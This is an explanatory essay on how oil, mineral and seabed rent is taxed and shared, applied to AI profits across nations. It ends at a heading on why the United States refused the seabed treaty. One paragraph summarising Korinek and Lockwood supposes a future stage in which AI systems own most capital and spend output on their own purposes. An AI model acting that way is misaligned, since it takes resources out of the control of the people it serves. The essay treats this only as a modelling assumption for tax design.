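# What resource rent sharing regimes teach about distributing AI wealth across nations

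## Resource rent and the regimes that share it

A resource rent sharing regime is a set of rules for dividing the profit from oil, minerals or another natural resource between the company that extracts it and other people with a claim to it. These are usually the citizens of the country where the resource lies. Some treaties give a claim to the citizens of a neighbouring state, and the law of the deep seabed gives everyone a claim on paper.

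Governments have been putting windfalls aside for the public since at least the mid-19th century, when Texas set up an investment fund to pay for schools, according to the British magazine Prospect. Kuwait and Kiribati began saving the proceeds of oil and phosphate exports in the 1950s, before either was independent, and Norway's oil fund dates from 1990. Oil, gas and mining supplied more than half of government revenue in many petroleum-rich countries and more than a fifth in mining countries, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries* (2012).

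### What rent is

Economic rent is income above what it takes to bring a resource, asset or activity into use. Resource rent is economic rent from a natural resource, which is its sale value minus all the costs of finding and extracting it. Those costs include a normal return on capital, roughly what investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk.

Two oil fields might both sell oil at the world price of $70 a barrel. At the first, in shallow water close to shore, finding the oil, pumping it and paying investors a normal return costs $20 a barrel. At the second, in deep water, the same things cost $65. That leaves a rent of $50 a barrel at the first field and $5 at the second. A company would have developed the first field for $20 a barrel, so a government could in principle collect the whole $50 without reducing production. Economists find rent attractive to tax because a well-designed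 tax on it should not discourage work or investment, whereas a tax on wages or ordinary profits discourages some.

An oil or ore deposit stays where it is, so a company cannot respond to a higher tax by moving it to another country. Deposits also differ considerably in quality, and much of the rent comes from those differences. In *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries*, the IMF economists Benninger, Devlin and colleagues (2024) list immobility and large scale among the traits that distinguish extractive projects, and add that the rent varies over time as well as between deposits. If the price in the example falls to $60, the deep-water field has no rent and nobody should want to build it.

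### How governments collect it

A royalty is a share of the value or quantity produced, which the producer owes whether or not it makes a profit. A 10 percent royalty brings in $7 a barrel from each field. That leaves $43 of rent at the cheap field, but the expensive field had only $5, so its investors earn less than a normal return, and a company that has not yet drilled there will stay away. Governments use royalties anyway because the money arrives from the first day of production and officials need to know little more than the price and the number of barrels.

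A rent tax is a tax on profit after the producer has deducted all costs and a normal return. At 60 percent, it yields $30 a barrel from the cheap field and $3 from the expensive one, and both still go ahead. In the usual version, the company carries its early losses forward and increases them each year by a fixed rate, the "uplift", which stands in for the normal return. With a 10 percent uplift, a company that spends $100 million in the first year can deduct $110 million from its second-year income before it owes any tax. The uplift is hard to set. Benninger and colleagues warn that if it is too high, the tax will never apply, and if it is too low, the tax will reduce the return that investors needed. Governments also can't fully observe a company's true costs, which is one reason actual tax rates stay well below 100 percent of the rent.

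Under production sharing, the state keeps ownership of the oil and the company works as its contractor. The IMF's *Fiscal Analysis of Resource Industries, FARI* compares this arrangement with the tax-and-royalty systems more common in mining. The company pays all the costs, takes some of the oil as reimbursement, and divides the rest with the government. Contracts often cap the reimbursement. With a cap of 60 percent of output and an even split of the remainder, the government receives at least 20 percent of the oil from the start, even while the project is losing money. It can take its share as oil and sell it, or take cash instead, as the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Oil, Gas, and Mining Fiscal Terms* explains.

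With state equity, the government owns part of the project. If it pays its share of the costs as they fall due, it takes the same share of the gains and losses, which is economically equivalent to a pure rent tax. Some governments borrow their share from the company and repay it out of production. Others receive shares without paying, but Benninger and colleagues call this "rarely 'free'", since the state often has to accept lower taxes in exchange. The state also receives nothing from these shares until the company makes a profit and decides to pay a dividend.

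Most countries mix these instruments. For many of them, Benninger and colleagues favour a royalty to bring in early revenue, the ordinary company income tax, and an additional rent tax on the most profitable projects. They also point out that a production sharing contract can reproduce any result of a tax-and-royalty system. A regime's rates and thresholds are therefore much more informative than its label.

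### What governments do with it

The simplest way to use oil money is to put it in the ordinary budget, where it pays for schools, soldiers and debt like any other revenue. But prices swing and deposits run out, so many governments save some of it in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that often draws on resource revenue. Tufts University professor Patrick Schena (2026) writes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that the basic function of such a fund is to hold and invest government savings for the current and future needs of citizens. Laws set how money enters the fund, and when and why the government may withdraw it.

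Norway's fund holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen by Prospect's count, and invests it in thousands of companies around the world so that the country depends less on oil. Alaska's Permanent Fund is much smaller, at $91 billion, but it is the best-known case of a cash dividend paid to each person. Residents aged one and over have received the dividend since 1982, and Schena gives the 2026 amount as $1,200. The fund now also helps pay for the state budget, so money paid to residents leaves the legislature less to spend on other things.

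A government could also send part of the rent abroad, by choice or because a treaty requires it. This is the rarest use of the rent and the one that matters most for sharing AI wealth across nations.

### Three questions, and two meanings of "capture"

People who debate these regimes often confuse three questions that need separate answers: who owns the resource, how much of the rent the owner collects, and who ends up with the money.

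Ownership of natural resources is usually clear on land. In most countries the state holds underground resources on behalf of present and future citizens, though in some places private landowners also receive royalties. Ownership can be less clear offshore, where two states may claim the same stretch of sea. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) defines the Area as the seabed beyond every country's jurisdiction and makes it the common heritage of humankind, a legal principle under which no state may own it and states must share its benefits equitably. A treaty body, the International Seabed Authority (ISA), licenses and regulates mining there and must share the proceeds.

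Revenue capture is the share of the rent that the public owner or a treaty body collects. The World Bank uses "capture" in this sense when it advises governments on how to enhance "rent-capture by the state". Benninger and colleagues measure something very close to it, the average effective tax rate, which is everything the government collects from a project divided by the project's cash flow before tax, with both discounted to present value. In the two-field example, the 10 percent royalty captures 14 percent of the rent at the cheap field and 140 percent at the expensive one, so nobody would drill at the expensive field. The rent tax captures 60 percent at both.

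Elite capture is the diversion of collected money to officials, factions or favoured firms. It is a failure, whereas the public owner generally wants more revenue capture, at least up to the point where investors leave. The two can easily occur together. If a government collects 80 percent of the rent and its officials divert half of that, citizens benefit from 40 percent. They would do better under a government that collected only 50 percent and lost none of it, even though that government would rank lower in a table of tax rates.

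Money can also fail to reach the public even when nobody steals it. A state-owned company that holds the government's shares may have a dividend policy that delays or limits what reaches the treasury. Rent that crosses a border can be lost at one more step, because treaties normally direct payments to governments, which may not pass the money on to their people.

### The main regimes

The table sorts the main regimes by who claims the resource and whether any money has gone outside the producing country. For digital profits, the "producing country" is where the company is based.

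| Regime | Who claims the resource | Has it paid anyone outside the producing country? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep seabed: UNCLOS and the ISA | Humankind as a whole | No. The ISA has had no mining proceeds to share. |
| National petroleum funds: Norway, Alaska | The state, for its own people | Not as a share of the rent, which goes to the home budget or to residents. |
| Revenue splits between states: Australia and Timor-Leste in the Timor Sea | Two states with overlapping claims | Yes, but only to the states with a claim. |
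| Levies on genetic data: the Cali Fund, under the UN biodiversity convention | Countries where the organisms come from, among others | Very little so far. Companies contribute voluntarily. |
| Levies on digital profits: a planned global tax treaty, and national digital services taxes | Countries where the users live | Not under the treaty, which never took effect. National taxes do bring money to the countries that levy them. |

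Among these regimes, the largest sums have stayed in the countries that collected them, while the regime with the most beneficiaries has had nothing to distribute. This may be an accident of timing, since nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially under an International Seabed Authority licence. Or states may promise generously when there is little to give away. The two explanations have very different implications for sharing AI wealth.

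### Why AI prompts the comparison

A few firms build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis write that AI development takes place mainly in a few high-income countries and China, and they worry that most nations will come to rely on foreign systems over which they have little influence. Oil follows a similar pattern, in that everyone uses it but the profit goes to a handful of jurisdictions.

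The profits could be very large, but for now that is mostly a forecast. Investors valued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). That valuation reflects expected future earnings, and Prospect notes that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have both struggled to turn a profit. Anthropic declared a profitable second quarter in 2026, but many industry watchers doubt the claim. Whether such profits would count as rent is a separate question.

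Public figures have also used the oil funds as models. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the US senator Bernie Sanders cites both Norway and Alaska, and argues that AI rests on the accumulated knowledge and labour of mankind, a public resource "far more valuable than oil". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a fund similar to Alaska's, according to a Financial Times story summarised in the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

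Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposal, the first dividend would go to "everyone in America", his office writes in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, although one would expect mankind to be paid if the resource belongs to mankind. Norway and Alaska offer no guidance on extending payments to people in other countries, because their funds exist to serve their own residents.

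Benefit sharing means giving other countries part of the money, access or capacity that a resource or technology yields. For AI, Clare and colleagues distinguish between sharing inputs, such as computing power and training, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing financial proceeds. They consider money the most flexible form for the recipient but see significant hurdles to sharing it in practice. Experience with oil and minerals is relevant mainly to sharing money.

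### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can show how a design changes incentives. For example, a royalty can deter a company from developing a deep-water field that it would still develop under a rent tax. Theory cannot settle whether a legislature will pass the tax or whether officials will collect it honestly. Treaty records show what states were willing to sign and what they later cut back. This is good evidence about bargaining power but poor evidence about how much money changes hands, because a treaty can require states to share revenue for decades while there is none.

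Revenue models forecast payments from regimes that have not yet paid. Their results depend on assumed prices, costs and discount rates (the rate at which a model reduces the value of future money). The IMF's model for oil and mining projects, for instance, assumes that governments and investors discount the future at the same rate, a simplification that Benninger and colleagues acknowledge. A modeller who expects a higher metal price will forecast a larger payment for every country.

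The accounts of operating funds record real money going in and out. They are the best proof that a regime can work, but weak evidence of why it works. Norway, for example, already had a capable civil service when it found oil, and its accounts do not show how much of the result came from the fund's rules and how much from the people running it. Natural experiments give better evidence of causes. In these, an outside event, such as an oil discovery or a jump in prices, gives money to some places and not to otherwise similar ones, so researchers can compare the two. Their findings may hold only for the places compared, and most concern money that stayed within one country.

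The closest evidence on payments across borders comes from states that divided oil revenue by treaty. There are few such cases, and the recipients already had a legal claim to the oil, while a country with no AI industry may have no comparable claim to AI revenue. Levies on genetic data and digital profits are closer to a levy on AI, because they tax something intangible that a company can move. But they are recent, so it is too early to tell whether low receipts in the first few years result from bad design or only from newness.

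## Economic theory: collecting rent and claiming a share of it

As the two oil fields showed, a 10 percent royalty can stop a project that would go ahead under a 60 percent rent tax. How much production a royalty prevents depends on its rate and on how close projects are to breaking even.

### Royalties and rent taxes

Suppose two mining projects each produce ore worth 100. Their costs, including a normal return for investors, are 40 and 95. The table compares a 10 percent royalty with a 78 percent rent tax, the rate Norway charges on petroleum profits.

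| | Cheap project | Expensive project |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 100 |
| Cost | 40 | 95 |
| Rent | 60 | 5 |
| 10% royalty | 10 | 10 |
| Company keeps after the royalty | 50 | −5 |
| 78% rent tax | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| Company keeps after the rent tax | 13.2 | 1.1 |

Under the royalty, the expensive project loses 5, so nobody builds it and the government collects only 10. Under the rent tax, companies build both projects and the government collects 50.7. The expensive project is still worth building because the 1.1 left after tax comes on top of the normal return, which the cost of 95 already includes.

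The same reasoning works for any price and cost. If the price is P, the cost is C and the rent tax rate is t, the company keeps (1 − t)(P − C), which is positive whenever P exceeds C. Under a royalty at rate r, it keeps (1 − r)P − C, which is positive only when C is below (1 − r)P. At a price of 100, a 10 percent royalty therefore makes every project that costs between 90 and 100 unprofitable. It also ends other projects sooner. The cost of each barrel usually rises as an oil field empties, and a company paying the royalty will stop pumping once that cost reaches 90, even though the oil is worth 100.

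High royalties do much more damage. A government would need a 46.8 percent royalty to collect 46.8 from the cheap project, and at that rate no company would develop a project costing more than 53.2.

The drawback of a rent tax is that officials need audited costs, whereas for a royalty they need only the sales. The company at the cheap project could buy equipment from its own subsidiary at an inflated price and report costs of 70 instead of 40. That would halve its rent tax, from 46.8 to 23.4. Companies can cheat on a royalty too, by selling ore cheaply to a subsidiary abroad, but officials can check that price against the world market. Head-office services and specially designed drilling platforms have no world price. A country with few auditors may do better with a royalty that deters some projects than with a rent tax it can't enforce.

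A tax on rent can also deter worthwhile investments if the government doesn't share the losses. Suppose a company spends 40 on a well that has an even chance of producing oil worth 100 or nothing. On average it gains 10. If the government takes 78 percent of the gain from a successful well but refunds nothing for a dry one, the company keeps 13.2 half the time and loses 40 the other half, for an average loss of 13.4. It won't drill. If the government also refunds 78 percent of the loss, the company gains 2.2 on average and drills. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026) warns that treating gains and losses symmetrically is difficult in practice. It adds that a very high profit may only be compensation for a risk that happened to pay off. This matters for AI, where investors back many companies and expect most of their money to come from a few.

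### Quasi-rent and the obsolescing bargain

Companies spend much of a project's cost before they sell anything. Suppose that 55 of the expensive project's 95 goes on building the mine and 40 on running it. Once the mine exists, the company will keep it open as long as the price covers the 40, and it will appear to earn 60 above its costs. Of that 60, only 5 is rent and the other 55 is quasi-rent, a return that looks like rent once the investment has been made, although nobody would have invested without it.

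A government could take 50 of the 60 and the mine would stay open, because the company would rather recover 10 of its 55 than nothing. Companies considering the next mine would see this and go elsewhere. A tax on quasi-rent can therefore look harmless for years, because old mines keep producing even though nobody builds new ones.

Before a company builds a mine, it can choose among countries, so a government that wants the investment offers low taxes. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, and the government gains bargaining power. The American economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). That same year, Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalise large copper mines that US companies had developed. President Salvador Allende then subtracted past "excess profits" from the compensation, which left nothing to pay for the biggest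 mines. Companies have learned to expect governments to change the terms, so they ask for contracts that freeze taxes or for a higher return at the start. A government that can't credibly promise restraint therefore ends up with a worse deal.

AI developers also have large sunk costs. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元*, Zhao Ying's (赵颖) Chinese summary of the Financial Times's reporting on OpenAI's audited accounts, puts the company's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion and the direct cost of earning it at $7.5 billion. The remaining $5.5 billion, or 42 percent of revenue, is not necessarily rent, because OpenAI would have had nothing to sell without research and development. It spent $19.2 billion on that in 2025, though some of the spending was for future models, so the two figures don't match up exactly.

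Whether the obsolescing bargain applies to AI depends on which government is bargaining. A country that hosts a data centre has less power than one that hosts a mine. Chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of a data centre's cost (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), and the owner can move them or not replace them when they wear out. A country that has only customers has even less power, because a developer can stop serving it without abandoning much local investment. The government of the country where a developer has its headquarters and staff has the most power. For most leading developers, that country is the United States.

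Developers are also signing contracts for computing power that they largely cannot cancel. Tully reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, listed $630 billion of these contracts, of which Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent by value. By November its committed infrastructure spending had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Since Anthropic owes most of this money whether or not it uses the capacity, a surprise tax on its revenue would not reduce its computing power much in the next few years, but it would affect how much capacity Anthropic and its rivals are willing to contract for afterwards.

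Selling shares also changes who would pay a later rent tax. Investors pay a price that already reflects the profits they expect, so the founders and early backers who sell at that price collect the rent. If those profits arrive, the new shareholders earn roughly a normal return, and a new tax would fall on them even though they never received the windfall. Governments can avoid much of this by announcing the tax before the shares change hands, but Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19.

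### Korinek and Lockwood on taxing AI

In their January 2026 paper, Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments should raise money if machines become able to do nearly all economically valuable work. They prefer taxing rent to taxing the normal return to capital, because a tax on the normal return discourages saving and investment.

Korinek and Lockwood expect the change to happen in two stages. In the first, human labour earns a shrinking share of income, but people still do most of the consuming. Wage taxes raise less and less revenue, and consumption taxes become the main source. A consumption tax at a constant rate has the advantage of giving people no reason to spend now rather than later. For the same reason, they would apply taxes on AI services, such as a tax on tokens (the units of text a model produces), only to final consumers.

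Rent taxes become more useful in this stage too. Today capital receives only about a third of output, so separating its rent from its normal return brings a limited benefit. To show what happens when labour disappears, Korinek and Lockwood use a model in which output depends on two things:

Y = A × K^γ × F^(1−γ)

K is capital that people can produce more of, such as servers, and F is a factor in fixed supply, such as land. A measures productivity, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, the owners of F receive a share 1 − γ of output, so if γ is 0.8 they receive a fifth. A government could tax that fifth very heavily without reducing the supply of F.

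If the government can't raise consumption taxes far enough, the best tax on the fixed factor satisfies Cov(u′(c), f) = 0, where f is how much of the factor a person owns and u′(c) is how much that person would benefit from a little extra consumption. If the owners are richer than everyone else, they benefit less from extra consumption, so the covariance is negative. The government should then raise the tax until owning more of the factor is no longer associated with being better off.

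Korinek and Lockwood list radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and unique datasets among the possible fixed factors. Chips and AI models are not on the list, because companies can make more of both. Profits above a normal return on chips or models would mostly be monopoly rent, income that a company earns because it has few competitors. Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments can also tax monopoly rent without distortion, provided they can tell it apart from quasi-rent and from returns that encourage further innovation. That is hard to do in an industry where companies spend heavily on research before they know whether it will work.

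In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and use a growing share of output for their own purposes. A tax on human consumption would miss that share, so governments have to tax the capital itself, including its normal return. Korinek and Lockwood compare this with harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best annual rate is 1 − β, where β is how much people value next year's consumption relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. It rises to about 11 percent with a 20 percent return on capital and different assumptions about how willing people are to postpone consumption.

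The model explains how a government could tax AI at low cost, but it includes only one government and one population, so it can't explain why any of the money should go abroad.

### Where the rent lies

Four kinds of company supply AI: chipmakers, firms that rent out computing power, model developers, and sellers of applications that use the models. Their profits differ greatly. The figures below come from NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI chips; Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026); Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026); The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*; and, for OpenAI's loss, Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

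| Layer | Company and period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | NVIDIA, quarter to October 25 | $115.8bn | $77.5bn | 67% |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, third quarter | $46.0bn | $17.8bn | 39% |
| Models | Anthropic, first half | $16.3bn | −$0.7bn | −4% |
| Models | OpenAI, third quarter | $10.0bn | −$10.9bn | −109% |

Rent is easiest to find in chips. NVIDIA's costs include years of research that could have failed, so some of its $77.5 billion quarterly profit is quasi-rent. But its operating expenses, which include research, were only $5.8 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. One quarter of profit would pay for more than three years of spending at that rate, and it's hard to believe investors needed a return that large. If only half of the profit were rent, a 78 percent tax on that half would raise about $30 billion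 a quarter.

Part of this rent probably comes from a chip shortage, and that part should shrink as factories expand and cloud companies such as Google and Amazon design more of their own chips. NVIDIA expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). One quarter's forecast is weak evidence of competition, since a margin can also fall when a company introduces a new product.

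Cloud profits are large, but earning them takes a lot of capital. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and that most of the 2026 spending is for AI data centres. If investors want a 10 percent annual return on those two sums, they need about $35 billion a year, which is half of what Amazon Web Services earns in a year at its third-quarter rate. This calculation is rough because Amazon spends some of the money on warehouse robots and satellites, and its cloud business also uses data centres from earlier years. Still, a good part of the 39 percent margin is likely to be a normal return on capital.

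Competition in the cloud is also strong. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that sales grew 103 percent in a year at Google Cloud and 39 percent at Amazon Web Services. Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in over the 12 months to September, mainly because of its AI investment. When rivals build this fast, they usually compete away most of the rent, although a shortage can keep prices high for a few years.

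Model developers are growing very quickly but so far have little or no rent to tax. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams 2026) says that Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $11.6 billion. Anthropic puts its third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion. Nolan reports that it made about $1.6 billion in the first half of the year, excluding share-based pay and charitable donations. A 10 percent royalty on its revenue for those six months would have taken all of that profit. A rent tax would have collected little from Anthropic and nothing from OpenAI.

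Much of the developers' income goes to the layers above them. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17.2 billion in 2025, more than its revenue that year. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it.

Any rent a model earns may not last long. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.2 billion, and 15 months later it was outselling OpenAI. Developers also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which trail the best closed models by months. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a model that then earns $1 billion a month above its running costs. If a free model of similar quality pushes the price down to the running cost after 14 months, the developer gains $4 billion, but if that happens after six months, it loses $4 billion. Oil companies face no equivalent risk,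 because a rival's discovery does not duplicate their fields.

Falling model prices would spread some of the benefits of AI across borders without a treaty, since users in every country would pay less. Heavy users would gain most, and a country with poor internet access would gain very little. Cheap models still need chips, so open-weight competition may move rent to NVIDIA instead of eliminating it. secwatch.observer reports that NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open-weight models.

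Applications are products that use a model to do a particular job, such as writing software or reviewing contracts. Their profits are hard to isolate because OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own applications, and Microsoft and Google report theirs together with older software. An application company can usually switch to a cheaper model, but its competitors can do the same, so lasting rent would have to come from something they can't copy, such as exclusive data or customers who find it hard to leave. Advertising might be one source. OpenAI said in August that its advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, but the company lost $10.9 billion in one quarter.

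An auditor would struggle even more with a company like Google, which designs chips, rents out computing power, develops models and sells applications. Such a company could move profit between these layers by changing the prices its divisions charge each other. It could therefore easily reduce what it owed under a levy on model developers alone, and the levy would miss NVIDIA completely.

### Pogge's Global Resources Dividend

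Even if a government can tax AI rent without harm, people in other countries need a reason to claim part of it. The best-known argument for sharing natural resource wealth this way comes from the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who proposed a Global Resources Dividend in the 1990s. Countries would keep control of their oil and minerals, but whenever they used or sold any, they would pay a small part of its value into a fund for ending severe poverty. Pogge compares the claim of the world's poor to preferred stock, shares that pay a dividend but carry no vote.

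Thomas Pogge's proposed Global Resources Dividend aimed to raise about 1 percent of world income, then roughly $300 billion a year. A charge of $2 a barrel on crude oil would have supplied a little under a fifth of that. Although Pogge called it a dividend, such a charge is a royalty, because producers owe it whether or not they make a profit. At a low rate, it would deter few projects. Producers would pass much of it on to buyers, so the countries that use the most oil would pay the most. If a country refused to pay, the others would put duties on its trade.

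Pogge gives three grounds for the dividend: rich countries use far more of the planet's resources than poor ones and pay the poor nothing for excluding them from those resources, they impose international rules that keep many people poor, and they owe part of their advantage to a history of conquest and slavery. A well-known reply is that natural resources explain little about which countries are rich. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls argued that political culture and institutions matter more, and gave Japan as an example of a country that did well with few resources. This is a good objection to the claim that resources make countries rich, but a weaker one to Pogge's first ground, because someone shut out of a common resource can ask for compensation even if other people owe most of their wealth to hard work.

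Applied directly to AI, the dividend would be modest because it would fall on the metals in chips and the fuel that powers data centres, not on AI profits. Pogge's point about international rules applies more broadly. AI companies depend on patents, copyright, trade secrets and trade agreements that governments enforce around the world, and poor countries had little influence over most of these rules. But the same is true of drugs, films and software, so the argument supports a claim on wealthy industries in general, not on AI in particular.

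### The argument from training data

A more specific argument for a claim on AI rests on the models' training data. Developers train them on books, articles, art and computer code by people all over the world, and mostly don't pay those people. The tax attorney Andrew Leahey calls human knowledge a resource "we collectively own" and compares training to drilling for oil. He contrasts Google's Gemini model with Microsoft's Windows, which was made without feeding in Stephen King's works or millions of other people's software projects. He concludes that AI companies owe the public more than ordinary corporate tax.

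Leahey bases his remedy on Alaska's severance tax, which producers owe on the oil they extract. He would tax each of a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, at millionths or billionths of a penny, and expects to raise tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model. Those rates are too low to raise that much. At a millionth of a penny, a model with a trillion parameters would owe $10,000. Raising $10 million from it would take a thousandth of a penny per parameter. The tax would also be a royalty on a model's size, regardless of profit, and developers could reduce it by training smaller models for longer.

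The argument could still be right even if the tax is wrong. One reply to it is that developers created most of the value, since anyone could collect public text but only a few companies have built frontier models, at a cost of billions of dollars. But the models would also be worthless without the text. When a product needs two inputs, removing either destroys all the value, so there is no obvious way to say which produced most of it. Any one author, though, contributed almost nothing, since a model trained without one novel would be practically the same. That makes it very hard for individual authors to bargain for payment and gives some support to a collective claim.

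Another reply is that data is not used up. Oil that one generation burns is gone, which is the usual reason for saving part of the proceeds for the next. A book is still there after a model has learned from it. Leahey writes that training "consumed" the information, but concedes that he lacks a better term. Authors can still lose income if people use a model instead of buying their work. That would be a reason to compensate those authors, but it wouldn't give everyone else a claim.

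I think most economists and lawyers would agree that the most serious reply is that having a claim to fair terms does not give someone a claim to ownership.

Someone who supplied an input on bad terms can ask for a fair price, meaning whatever an honest bargain would have produced, but that does not make the supplier a part owner of the business. A teacher has no right to a share of a former pupil's salary, even if the pupil could not have earned it without the lessons. Defenders of the training data argument can answer that the teacher received a wage and most of the authors received nothing. That difference supports a payment, perhaps a large one, but not a permanent share of all AI profits.

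Even a successful claim might send money to the wrong countries if the aim is to help poor ones. About half of all websites are in English, and people in rich countries have written much of the text that developers use. A fund that paid countries according to their contribution would pay the United States and Britain far more than Chad. Pogge's dividend would do the opposite, because it pays people according to their poverty. To defend equal or need-based payments, supporters of the training data argument have to treat recorded knowledge as the joint property of everyone, including people who wrote none of it.

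No treaty does this. Copyright belongs to particular authors or publishers, and when it expires, anyone, including an AI company, may use the work for free. By contrast, states agreed in 1982 that the minerals of the deep seabed belong to humankind as a whole.

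## The treaty record: how the seabed regime was built, cut back and bypassed

The idea behind that agreement dates from 1 November 1967, when Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the General Assembly to prevent a race for the ocean floor. Companies had become interested in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps on the deep seabed containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Pardo proposed a treaty that would bar countries from claiming the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and an international agency that would license its use and spend the proceeds mainly on poor countries. He estimated that the agency could have $5 billion a year to spend by 1975.

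His estimate assumed that each country's control would end 12 miles from its coast or where the water reached a depth of 200 metres, which would have left the agency a good deal of offshore oil. President Richard Nixon made a similar proposal in May 1970, under which countries would give up their claims to the seabed below 200 metres and some of the royalties from there would go to developing countries. That December, the General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions and the United States in favour.

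The declaration left open where national jurisdiction ended. In the treaty negotiations, which ran from 1973 to 1982, coastal states took control of the seabed out to 200 nautical miles, and further where the continental shelf extends beyond that. Most of the known offshore oil lay inside those limits, and coastal states kept it, owing only a small payment under Article 82 on production from the shelf beyond 200 miles. This left humankind with the nodules, which nobody had mined commercially.

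Diplomats in the 1970s didn't think the nodules were worthless, even though the treaty record fits the suspicion that states promise generously when there is little to give away. Several groups of companies were testing equipment in the Pacific, and many experts expected commercial mining within a decade or two. Governments also spent years arguing over nickel quotas, which they would hardly have done if they had expected no mining.

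### The 1982 design

Developing countries wanted the ISA to do all the mining itself, while industrial countries wanted it to license companies and do little else. Part XI of the 1982 UNCLOS text, which covers the Area, combined the two approaches. It created the Enterprise, a mining company that the ISA would own, but also let states and private companies mine under contract with the ISA if a member state sponsored them.

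The Enterprise would start with no money, sites or technology, so the treaty made others supply them. Member states had to finance its first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts.

The Enterprise would get its sites from its competitors. A company that wanted a contract had to find an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and give the ISA its survey data on both. The ISA then had 45 days to choose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company could mine only the other. A company that put all the best nodules in one part would risk losing them. The ISA also got a surveyed site without paying for the exploration.

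Contractors also had to promise to sell the Enterprise their mining technology on fair commercial terms if it couldn't buy equivalent technology on the open market. They could use suppliers' technology only if its owner assured them in writing that the Enterprise could have it too.

Countries that mined the same metals on land feared that seabed mining would lower prices, so the treaty limited seabed nickel production. The limit would last up to 25 years, counted from five years before the first commercial mine. In any year, the ceiling equalled the growth in world nickel use over the five years before mining began, plus 60 percent of the growth after that. If the world used 1 million tonnes a year just before the period started, and use grew by 3 percent a year, the ceiling in the first year of mining would be about 180,000 tonnes. The treaty reserved 38,000 tonnes of that for the Enterprise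 and allowed no mine more than 46,500, which left room for three full-sized private mines in the whole Area.

Annex III, Article 13 set the payments. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) reprints the original terms. A company paid $500,000 to apply for a contract and $1 million a year once it had one. When production began, it chose between a royalty alone and a lower royalty plus a share of its profit.

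| Payment to the ISA | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: royalty alone, on the value of the metals | 5% | 12% |
| Choice 2: royalty on the value of the metals | 2% | 4% |
| plus a share of mining profit, up to a 10% return | 35% | 40% |
| on profit between a 10% and a 20% return | 42.5% | 50% |
| on profit above a 20% return | 50% | 70% |

The early period was ten years under the first choice, while under the second it lasted until the company had recovered its development costs with 10 percent annual interest. The profit share applied only to profit from mining, not from processing the metals. The treaty divided a company's profit between the two in proportion to what it had spent on developing each.

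Suppose a company sells $1 billion of metals in a year and makes $400 million after costs. It spent $1.6 billion on development, including $400 million on mining. Because mining took a quarter of the development spending, a quarter of the profit, $100 million, counts as mining profit. That is a 25 percent return on the mining investment. The company would owe $20 million in royalty and $41 million in profit share for a year in the early period, and $40 million and $50 million for a year in the later period. Under a royalty alone, it would owe $50 million a year at first and $120 million a year later.

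The 10 percent interest resembles the uplift in a rent tax, but the second choice was not a pure rent tax. The ISA took at least 35 percent of mining profit from the first dollar, including the part investors needed as a normal return. Companies also couldn't deduct the income tax they paid at home.

### Why the United States refused

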